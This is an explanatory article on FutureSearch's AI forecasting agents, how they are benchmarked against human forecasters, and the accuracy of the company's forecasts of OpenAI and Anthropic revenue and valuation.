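# Dan Schwarz and FutureSearch: AI Forecasting Agents and Forecasts of AI Progress

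## Who is Dan Schwarz, and how do FutureSearch's forecasting agents work?

Dan Schwarz is the co-founder and chief executive of FutureSearch, a start-up that has worked on AI forecasting agents since 2023. A forecasting agent is an AI system that searches for information, reasons over it and gives a probability or a range for a future outcome, such as whether a bill will pass by December or what a company will earn in 2030. The idea comes from human forecasters, who since Philip Tetlock's tournaments of the early 2010s have made numerical forecasts of elections, wars and court rulings and tracked their accuracy. Schwarz wants software to do the same work, and in 2026 the company began to claim that its software does so at a superhuman level.

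Schwarz has a degree in symbolic systems from Stanford. He worked as an engineer on Google Search and Google's translation research, and at Waymo, the self-driving car company. He also built the internal prediction market that Google still runs, which uses bets on an outcome to estimate its probability. He then became chief technology officer of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. FutureSearch's staff page lists nine colleagues besides him, five of whom had also worked at Metaculus. In a mid-2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he recalled that FutureSearch's first forecaster ran on Anthropic's Claude 2 and impressed almost nobody.

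### Keeping score

Forecasters measure their accuracy over many questions, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference penalizes overconfidence. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, while one who always says 90% will average 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

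Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. A forecaster can achieve it with little effort. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a meteorologist who never looks at the radar and forecasts London's average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The ability to make such distinctions is called refinement. A Brier score equals calibration error minus refinement, plus a constant that depends only on how often the events happen.

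### Why Schwarz wanted more than a number

When Schwarz introduced FutureSearch to other forecasters in 2024, he focused mostly on the reasoning behind forecasts. He said that forecasting platforms produce good probabilities but lose most of what forecasters learn while making them. Senior people would glance at a calibration chart, nod, and ask how they were supposed to use it, even when he had picked the questions for their relevance. Google DeepMind had hired forecasters from the Swift Centre even though it could already read Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and had a large internal prediction market. Schwarz took this as a sign that the lab wanted explanations.

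He blamed the tournaments, where an entrant with thirty to fifty questions cannot spend ten hours on each, and the winners tend to be the people who put in the most time. Averaging a crowd's forecasts does not help the reader either, because it combines their views without resolving their disagreements. Schwarz wanted forecasts that link their facts to primary sources and give reasons that people on opposite sides have already debated. He also wanted explicit models, simple enough that a reader could change a number and see how the answer changes.

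Some readers disagreed. One replied that bare numbers are useful for weather and elections, or when a long-running forecast suddenly shifts. Schwarz agreed that a sudden shift is informative, but thought that a campaign deciding where to spend its next advertising dollar needs a model of voters. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the terminology. He thought Schwarz was really describing in-depth research with a forecasting flavour, and that it would be more natural to call it that. Lifland's description fits what FutureSearch later built fairly well.

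### From a question to a probability

Schwarz said in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is "good research and reasoning on verifiable things about the present". The team learned this in late 2023, when expert forecasters read the early system's output and saw that it had current facts wrong, for instance about the war in Ukraine, which skilled judgment can't make up for.

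The research step uses a ReAct agent, a standard design in which a language model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools are a web search and a page reader. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, each agent had up to ten rounds and could launch several searches and page reads in each. In a typical run, the agent read 50 to 300 search snippets and 5 to 20 full pages. The run took five or six minutes and cost between $0.14 and $0.55.

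The scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its tools and steps, also affects the score, and the effect varies by model. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compared the same models, with the same prompts, in the company's own scaffold and in the agent kits that the models' vendors supply. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 in its vendor's kit, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly in its vendor's kit at high reasoning effort and was slightly worse at maximum effort.

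Next, an agent can break the question down. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, then research and forecast those before a model answered the main question. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The paper calls the gain significant, but it held in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions, just under the customary 95%. The subquestion research also took place two days after the main research, so the agents may have found more recent news.

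Little is public about how FutureSearch's product turns research into a forecast, which Schwarz calls "mostly FutureSearch's proprietary edge". In the published experiments, a model reads the research, writes a short rationale and gives a probability. Liptay and colleagues list some ways a system can improve accuracy: average several runs, read forecasts on related questions, adjust its probabilities using past calibration curves, answer a longer-range version of the question first, or correct for biases in its written rationale. They don't report how much each contributes.

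Averaging is the easiest to check. On 1,367 questions about late 2025, the best single agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.130, and the plain mean of four agents scored 0.125. FutureSearch's own forecaster scored 0.119 and cost $1.68 per question, compared with $0.55 for the Opus agent. The public version of the tool also "runs a team of forecasters", according to FutureSearch's software documentation, and Schwarz says a forecast usually costs a dollar or two. A newer feature lets each forecast draw on stored earlier ones.

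The 80% figure is Schwarz's impression of where the work lies, and the other 20% seems to matter a good deal for accuracy. Liptay and colleagues gave four models identical research summaries and allowed no further searching. Opus 4.6's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 (lower is better), which supports the emphasis on research. But given the same summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 using a simple prompt and 0.129 using a longer one full of forecasting advice, about the same as Opus scored with its own searches.

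FutureSearch keeps its forecasting method secret, which is slightly at odds with the 2024 argument for visible reasons, but it does publish the reasons for its forecasts. For 1,417 test questions, FutureSearch (2026) released the research behind each forecast (about eight to ten pages per question), the probability, and the written rationale, including the strongest arguments on each side.

### Testing research on a frozen web

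*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents research the present on the web, which may be most of the work in forecasting. It began with 89 tasks of eight types and has since grown to 169. In one task, agents must find the total number of a certain class of medical device recalls, and in another they must list the working satellites that accidental high-speed collisions have hit. About 40% of the original tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients, and skilled people worked out the answers in advance. According to the paper, a perfect agent would score roughly 0.8 rather than 1, because some answers are matters of judgment and language models do part of the grading.

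A hard research task can become easy once somebody publishes the answer online, so FutureSearch uses RetroSearch to give agents a frozen version of the web. When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch runs a live Google search, looks up each result in a store of previously scraped pages, and drops any result it has no copy of. A language model then writes new snippets from the stored text, and RetroSearch returns the list in Google's usual format. Nine of the eleven models that Bosse and colleagues compared scored lower on the frozen web than on the live one (OpenAI's o3 got 0.46 against 0.51), but the models ranked in broadly the same order.

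On FutureSearch's (2026) leaderboard of 10 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort led with 0.553, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 0.549 and Opus 4.5 with 0.548. Newer models do not always do better. Opus 4.8 at high effort scored 0.502, and GPT-5.4 at low effort came last with 0.351, well below the older GPT-5 at the same setting (0.496). Opus 4.8 spent about a third less money and time per task than Opus 4.6, so it may have stopped looking sooner. The 2025 paper had already described agents settling for the first passable answer. Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-5 scored slightly worse at high effort than at low.

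### Forecasting the past

Forecasts are harder to test than research because the answers arrive late. A developer who changes a prompt today must wait a few months for a live tournament to show whether the change helped, and by then the news, the questions and the rival bots have all changed too. Pastcasting avoids the wait by having the agent forecast questions that have already resolved, while hiding everything published after a chosen date. The danger is leakage, where the agent gets information about the outcome through the search tool or the model's own training data.

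*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition of the company's pastcasting test, with 299 questions and tens of thousands of stored web pages for each. RetroSearch serves the pages and enforces the cutoff dates. Bosse and colleagues automated question writing for a larger edition, which needed more questions than people could comfortably write. They gave agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, from which the agents proposed 14,073 questions. Other agents removed any that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, leaving 1,499. Three months later, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up what had happened, with Claude Opus 4.5 stepping in where they disagreed.

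An expert forecaster checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, and the paper estimates that this is true of about 4% of its questions, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters reviewed a sample of 149 questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as flawed. About 71% of the questions resolve "no". The paper notes that when a large institution announces a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" is almost always no.

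After pruning, 1,417 of these questions became Bench to the Future 2, the benchmark used for the Opus and Gemini comparisons above. It became outdated quickly, because Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' October 2025 starting point. Liptay and colleagues accept that the method needs a new benchmark periodically.

The third edition has 2,386 questions: 2,015 binary ones and 371 that ask for a number. Agents forecast them as of dates in late April or May 2026. Numeric forecasts get a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole range of possible values, and each counts three times as much as a binary forecast in the pooled score. That gives the numeric questions a little over a third of the total weight. Each edition has different questions, so a score on one says nothing about progress since another.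 In mid-November 2026 the board showed nine entries, which FutureSearch had tested between June and August, and none of them was a Google model. These were the top five:

| Agent (reasoning effort) | Pooled | Binary | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 (extra high) | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
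| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |

FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 5 is small but statistically solid, because the company compares the two question by question. The FutureSearch entry combines several agent runs, including one powered by Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, leaves the entry out because it is not a single model. The models also ran at different effort settings, so the table does not show how well GPT-6 Astra could do with as much reasoning as the Claude models had.

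Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, so before publishing its score FutureSearch checked whether the model had learned the answers in training. FutureSearch asked it about five surprising events of May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its recall seemed to fade around March. If it had learned the answers, its advantage over other models would have been larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, but it was not. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models, and in its largest wins, the sources that mattered all predated the question.

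These are sensible checks, though five quiz questions are not many and the company ran the tests on its own benchmark. FutureSearch says it cannot rule out that a model with better knowledge of the news of spring 2026 may search more effectively, even without knowing any outcome. RetroSearch may also leak later information because it takes the order of its results from a live search. Bosse and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and assumed the leak to be minimal. It is more worrying for a forecasting question than for a research task, since a page may rank highly today because of what happened later.

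Outside researchers have criticised the frozen web for a different reason. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that in such benchmarks an agent can research only what the creators chose to collect. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lists Bench to the Future among the tests that cut agents off from the real web. The second edition stores about 10,000 pages per question, but it may still lack pages an agent needs. The Opus 4.6 agent attempted 200 hard questions from that edition eight times each, and on 45% of them its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% every time. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether in these cases the crucial page was missing, the question was too hard, or the outcome was just unlikely.

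Developers may also tune a system to the questions used to test it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a survey of eleven analyses, notes that most claims of parity with the best humans rest on resolved questions, and that live tests with large samples have not reliably reproduced them. FutureSearch accepts the general point and treats live tournaments, including those that compare bots with people, as the authoritative test. It uses pastcasting for development, where a full run through the questions costs about $2,000 and finishes within hours. Pastcasting still can't reliably detect small differences between models. On an earlier version of the third edition with about 1,900 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, a statistical tie.

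### Where the agents go wrong

The second edition records every search and every page an agent reads, so Liptay and colleagues could study why forecasts fail. They selected the roughly 5% of questions where the Opus 4.6 agent scored worst and the roughly 5% where it trailed FutureSearch's better forecaster by the most, for a total of 130. Expert human forecasters then read the agent's work and thought most of it was good even on these questions, but they found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 cases.

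One question concerned a Brazilian bill on the circular economy. Its sponsors had repeatedly got it onto the lower house's voting schedule during 2025, but the house had never voted on it. The agent cited that record and industry opposition, and gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. The house approved it on 29 October, twelve days before Brazil hosted the opening of COP30, the United Nations climate summit. The government wanted an achievement to present there. The agent had run 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned the summit or the climate. FutureSearch's forecaster called COP30 a strong political catalyst and gave the bill a 70% chance.

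A second run of the Opus agent found the material on COP30 but still gave a probability of only 35%. The same miss resulted from inadequate research in one run and poor judgment in the other, so better search alone may not fix it.

Agents also took leaders at their word. When the president of Nigeria's university lecturers' union threatened a total strike with "no going back", the Opus agent gave a new strike a 72% chance, though it had read his remark that the union would meet again before deciding. FutureSearch's forecaster gave it a 30% chance. The two sides signed an agreement in December.

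To limit hindsight bias, the paper uses comparison forecasts from a system that did not know the outcomes. This only partly works, because the choice of questions did depend on the outcomes, so a case where the better forecaster was unlucky would have been left out. For the paper, a model also ranked the themes each rationale emphasised. Asking in advance why the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three themes in 38% of the FutureSearch forecaster's rationales and in under 10% of the Opus agent's. Some of that gap may be due to format, since FutureSearch's forecaster wrote to a set structure and the Opus agent did not.

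## Can AI forecast as well as the best human forecasters?

In September 2024, Schwarz and his colleagues thought that AI was not yet close to matching the best human forecasters. Four papers that year had claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting, and a Twitter thread about one of them got more than half a million views in two days. FutureSearch published a rebuttal of all four. At the top, it disclosed that it had an interest in the question, because much of its work would be obsolete if a language model with a few prompts could produce superhuman forecasts.

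### The 2024 critique

FutureSearch proposed calling an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd's forecast on a large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and human-level if it does about as well as the crowd. One reader objected that this bar is unfairly high because the crowd already performs at a superhuman level. FutureSearch replied that a few people do reach roughly that level, and that the comparison with the crowd came from the papers themselves.

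The rebuttal listed four warning signs. A system may miss recent news. It may rely on poor sources, which confuse language models even more than they confuse people. It may skip simple calculations, such as how often similar events have happened before. Finally, its makers may have tested it on already resolved questions, where leakage is very hard to prevent. FutureSearch now does most of its own testing on resolved questions, using its frozen web.

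Two of the refutations need only arithmetic. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions. Nine of the models could not search for news. They concluded that the models matched a human crowd, but they counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so anyone scoring up to 0.271 would have counted as its equal, including someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25. The same rule would count a forecaster who knew every answer in advance as equal to one who gave each true outcome about 72%.

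FutureSearch thought much better of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) by Halawi and colleagues, whose system did real research. The abstract said that the system "nears the crowd aggregate". The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a gap of 0.03, and Halawi and colleagues treated 0.02 as a large margin elsewhere in the paper. FutureSearch accepted the results but objected to the impression that the title and conclusions gave.

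The other two papers had weaker comparisons. Hsieh and colleagues compared a prediction market's forecasts from April 2024 with AI forecasts made later, when more information was available. Phan and colleagues' system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd (lower is better), but only after a statistical correction to its probabilities that was not applied to the crowd's. The system's uncorrected score was 0.0999, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

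FutureSearch concluded that AI could already beat average and even experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any system was close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters.

### How Schwarz's answer changed

By mid-2025 Schwarz had partly changed his view. In The Futurists' podcast *Machine Forecasting*, he said that people working with AI had already surpassed people working alone, but that AI alone still fell short.

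In July 2026, Schwarz told interviewers that AI forecasting had reached a superhuman level, and that most of the change had come in the previous six months. According to The Transcript Desk, he thought AI had passed individual forecasters and reached the level of expert teams "faster than anybody noticed". As evidence, he cited the Metaculus contests, the ForecastBench benchmark, and profits on prediction markets, but said that "none of these three methods is very credible on its own".

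At the time, the best Metaculus evidence was against him. In the latest published contest between bots and Metaculus's top human forecasters, which covered spring 2025, the humans had won easily. The 2026 results, published that September and December, support him much better.

### Bots against the Metaculus Pros

Metaculus selects and pays Pro Forecasters, people with excellent forecasting records who also explain their reasoning clearly. In each contest, ten Pros and a large field of bots forecast some of the same questions before the outcomes are known, so no one can have seen the answers. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't forecast.

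The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means equal accuracy. At −20, the bots typically give 57% to an outcome that the Pros give 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
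| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no improvement relative to the Pros over the first four contests. Metaculus suggested that the Pros had learned to work as a team, and that the numeric and multiple-choice questions it added in 2025 were hard for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, every Pro beat every bot on 93 shared questions.

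The gap then almost closed. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives the spring results on 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros might still have been almost five points better, or the bots slightly better. The summer contest was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

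Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. In the 2025 contest, the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which may have helped their scores.

These contests meet most of FutureSearch's 2024 conditions. The questions are live, and in 2025 Metaculus randomly selected which ones the Pros would answer. The Pros are harder to beat than the crowd in FutureSearch's definition, since they rank well ahead of the community prediction, Metaculus's combined forecast from all users, on the site's own leaderboard. A system that ties with the Pros may therefore be superhuman by the 2024 definition.

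The evidence is weaker for any single system. The bot team pools ten entries, and in the spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, according to Metaculus. Each season also has only about a hundred questions, which is a small sample for a claim of consistent superiority.

FutureSearch's own results are good but cover only a short period. It came 41st among the bots in the spring because it forecast only 51 of the 297 questions, though its average score would have put it in the top five. In the summer it came second of 284, less than half a percent behind a bot called laertes. FutureSearch also lists its results in MiniBench, a bot contest that Metaculus starts every two weeks. It won three of the eleven rounds scored between June and October 2026, and came 17th of 407 in the last one.

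### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same questions, about fifty each season. Humans took the first two places in the spring of 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In early July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

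AI systems then took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Laertes finished first with 1,099 points, the first time an AI had won. FutureSearch scored 1,022, behind two people and ahead of all the other human forecasters.

Luck can strongly affect the result of a tournament with only fifty questions, and when many strong bots compete, it is more likely that one of them will win. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. But although he had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, he said in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close. He had come to think that judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a full analysis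 would take too long, and an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

Strictly, a superforecaster is someone certified by Good Judgment, the company that continues Philip Tetlock's forecasting work, so Metaculus Pros are not necessarily superforecasters. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters in this sense. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

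In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

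FutureSearch had pointed out about the Schoenegger paper that failing to find a difference does not establish equality. But the institute had much more data than that paper's 31 questions, and it cautioned that its results fitted parity better than AI superiority. Schwarz said in July that FutureSearch was among the systems above the superforecasters' median. In November, FutureSearch's best entry ranked 19th of 506, scoring 67.6 to the leader's 69.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

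Good Judgment rejected the comparison in *Not So Fast*, noting that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. They usually work in teams and revise their forecasts, and research from Tetlock's project found that teams beat individuals. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment added in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions. He invited the AI companies to a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and said that none had accepted.

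Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, which allows an imperfect comparison across different questions. No adjustment can show how well a team of superforecasters would do with today's AI tools.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as evidence that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Good Judgment has said that a new round in the same format would only produce another baseline that goes out of date.

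### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, an analyst writing as Dominus (2026) examined how much the entrants add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus thought it fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both then did significantly better than the market.

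The main test compares the entrants with a more accurate price, from ten days after the one they were shown. Dominus instead describes them as failing to beat the price they were shown. Still, about 75% of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied that earlier price.

Simple systems rely heavily on the market price. Without it, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the market questions, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price. These models lack the research tools of a specialised forecasting agent, so we can't infer much about how FutureSearch's system would do without a price. But the result does make ForecastBench's market scores weaker evidence of independent judgment than they first appear.

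The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasons, so the comparison with the AI systems is fairer than the copying objection alone suggests.

### Why profits are a weak test

Making money in real markets might be better evidence of forecasting skill. Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch told him it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

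Schwarz doesn't consider such stories strong evidence. He says most AI systems making money on Polymarket, another prediction market, are not better at predicting anything. They earn a margin by offering to buy and sell, exploit price differences between markets, or react to news before others do. He thinks most professional investors also make their money in ways that have little to do with forecasting. One hedge fund told him about a plan to trade on Bitcoin's volatility within 300 seconds of breaking news. If a fund did have an exceptional forecaster, it would keep quiet, so a lack of visible profits isn't strong evidence either.

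FutureSearch has made and published hundreds of trades on Polymarket and Kalshi. Once a week it looks for busy markets, preferably on geopolitics, and bets where it disagrees with the price. These bets depend on forecasting, and Schwarz argues that a profitable one means beating everyone who helped set the price. But he says the company's profits fluctuate wildly and the sample is too small to conclude much.

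The stock portfolio dates from August 2025, when FutureSearch published rankings from a simple model of each company's future finances. Schwarz later said the portfolio looked "extremely good", but that this only showed how well one method had worked ten months earlier. A portfolio over one period is a single, noisy result, so luck is hard to rule out, as Alexander noted.

### Is there a ceiling?

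In its article on the summer Cup, which Jutarnji list published in Croatian as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), The Economist asked whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The answer determines whether AI will stop at about the level of the best humans or become much better at forecasting than they are.

AI can far surpass humans at chess, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple tools. They think much of what happens in the world is random, and that skilled people already predict most of the rest. Schwarz says human superforecasters tend to agree. In his experience, they see their own work as close to optimal and expect any further gains to be tiny.

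Schwarz thinks there is "quite a lot of room" for AI forecasts to improve. He believes the world contains patterns too detailed for people to notice, and that more capable systems will find them. He expects AI forecasts to become more accurate but harder for people to understand, with surprising conclusions that turn out to be right. He admits he cannot prove this.

Daniel Reeves has given the best quantitative case for a low ceiling on forecasting skill. In a 2010 study of American football games and film revenues, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than guessing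 50% every time, while the Pros' score on Metaculus was about 0.13 better. Skill evidently matters more on Metaculus questions, but this comparison doesn't show how much forecasters could still improve.

Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond top humans. To estimate how far, he used a scale on which the Pros score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will reach about 56. If its advantage is more like that of computers over people at chess, it will reach about 85. These calculations are rough, and some were made with AI help. Schwarz supplied the scores for specialised forecasting systems on the graph Alexander used. Alexander called this an obvious conflict of interest, though the data were public.

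Even large gains on this scale can look modest in practice. Suppose a market puts an event's probability at 50%, and the event later happens. Alexander estimates that an AI scoring 56 would have forecast 54% on average, and one scoring 85 would have forecast 62%. He would be excited by either, because when he consults a market, he usually already knows that the probability isn't 10% or 90% and wants to learn whether it is 55% or 75%.

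The bots should level off near the Pros if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, but soon pull clearly ahead if Schwarz is. The 2026 contests fit both views so far, because the change between spring and summer was far too small to show which is right. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two, but the two sides may still disagree about whether a move from 50% to 54% is meaningful.

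## How accurate have FutureSearch's forecasts about AI companies been?

Contests and benchmarks score forecasters on hundreds of short questions. FutureSearch has made far fewer forecasts about AI companies, but they include the models and reasons that Schwarz wanted from the start, and the outcomes of several are now known. The forecasts were made in different ways, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one system. In the mid-2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said that people made the early ones, people working with AI made later ones, and AI now does most of the work.

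### OpenAI's revenue

In June 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had reached $3.4 billion in annualized revenue, meaning its current recurring revenue scaled to a full year. Outsiders did not know how much came from each product. *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue* (Schwarz, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) estimated that $1.9 billion came from ChatGPT Plus (the consumer plan), $714 million from ChatGPT Enterprise, $290 million from ChatGPT Team, and $510 million from the API, which lets developers use the models in their own software.

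Schwarz and his colleagues expected OpenAI's finances to shape its business decisions over the following months, and therefore its research priorities. One reader doubted this because most of OpenAI's value to investors came from what the technology might become. Schwarz replied that current finances, growth rates and future plans all affect the company's thinking. He and his colleagues concluded that apps mattered much more to OpenAI than the API, and consumers much more than businesses.

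FutureSearch collected the public data, discarded what looked unreliable, and chose the calculation that needed the least guesswork. For each subscription plan, it multiplied its estimate of the number of seats by the monthly price, so 1.19 million Enterprise seats at $50 a month came to $714 million a year. Some of the seat estimates were speculative. For example, the split between Enterprise and Team was based on the ratio at comparable apps. The API figure was what remained of the $3.4 billion after subtracting the subscriptions.

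That September, The Information reported on a leaked email in which OpenAI's chief operating officer said the company had more than 10 million Plus subscribers and one million on "higher-priced plans". In *OpenAI's Financials*, FutureSearch graded its estimates against the leak. Its estimate of 7.7 million Plus subscribers in June held up well, since it fits 10 million in September if the number grew by about 30% over the summer. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted company documents with a similar total. FutureSearch's estimate of 980,000 Team seats was far too high, as the true number was probably about 100,000. FutureSearch calls its Enterprise figure of 1.2 million possibly right but probably too high. This seems generous, because the leaked total for all the higher-priced plans was only one million.

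FutureSearch also graded its API figure of $510 million as about right, and The Information's rival figure of $1 billion as badly wrong. When a reader raised the $1 billion figure in July 2024, FutureSearch's co-founder Lawrence Phillips replied that it implied OpenAI had grown by only $200 million between early April and mid-June, after growing by $1.2 billion in the previous quarter. That is a good argument against $1 billion, but it doesn't establish $510 million. With 100,000 seats, the Team plan would have earned about $30 million instead of $290 million, leaving about $770 million for the API unless Plus earned more than FutureSearch thought.

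In August 2024, FutureSearch went further and said API revenue was falling because OpenAI was cutting prices faster than traffic was growing. A year after the original estimate, OpenAI told CNBC that the API supplied about a third of its $10 billion ARR, more than six times what FutureSearch had estimated. In a 2026 review added to *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024), FutureSearch called its claim clearly wrong and said it had mistaken a snapshot for a trend. The same article estimated that 75% of API revenue was left after computing costs. OpenAI has never disclosed that number, so nobody outside the company can check it.

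In May 2025, FutureSearch's next forecast, *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), gave a median of $39 billion for OpenAI's ARR by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. The low end assumed tougher competition, departing staff and too few data centres. The high end required AI agents that could replace human workers in fields such as customer service and software engineering. In the median case, agents would bring in only $3.7 billion.

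OpenAI passed the median early. Its audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*, and its run rate was near $50 billion by the end of September 2026. In *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026), FutureSearch now forecasts $95 billion for mid-2027, well above the top of its old range. FutureSearch had thought OpenAI could reach $100 billion by then only through a huge new agent business.

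Most of this revision came after June 2026, when the median was still $42 billion and OpenAI's run rate had stayed near $25 billion for several months. FutureSearch raised the median to $64.5 billion in August and $92 billion in October, as growth resumed. A run rate scales up the most recent sales to a full year, so it can overstate a year's revenue if growth stalls again. The 2025 range still looks too low, although one outcome in ten should fall above a well-calibrated 90th percentile.

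### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) and *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) record how its median forecasts moved over the year:

| Version (2026) | Date Anthropic prices its shares | Value at first day's close | ARR in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
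| 31 March | March 2027 | $560 billion | – |
| 8 April | – | $643 billion | – |
| 10–18 June | 15 December 2026 | $1.10 trillion | $93 billion |
| 6 August | 30 November 2026 | – | $115 billion |
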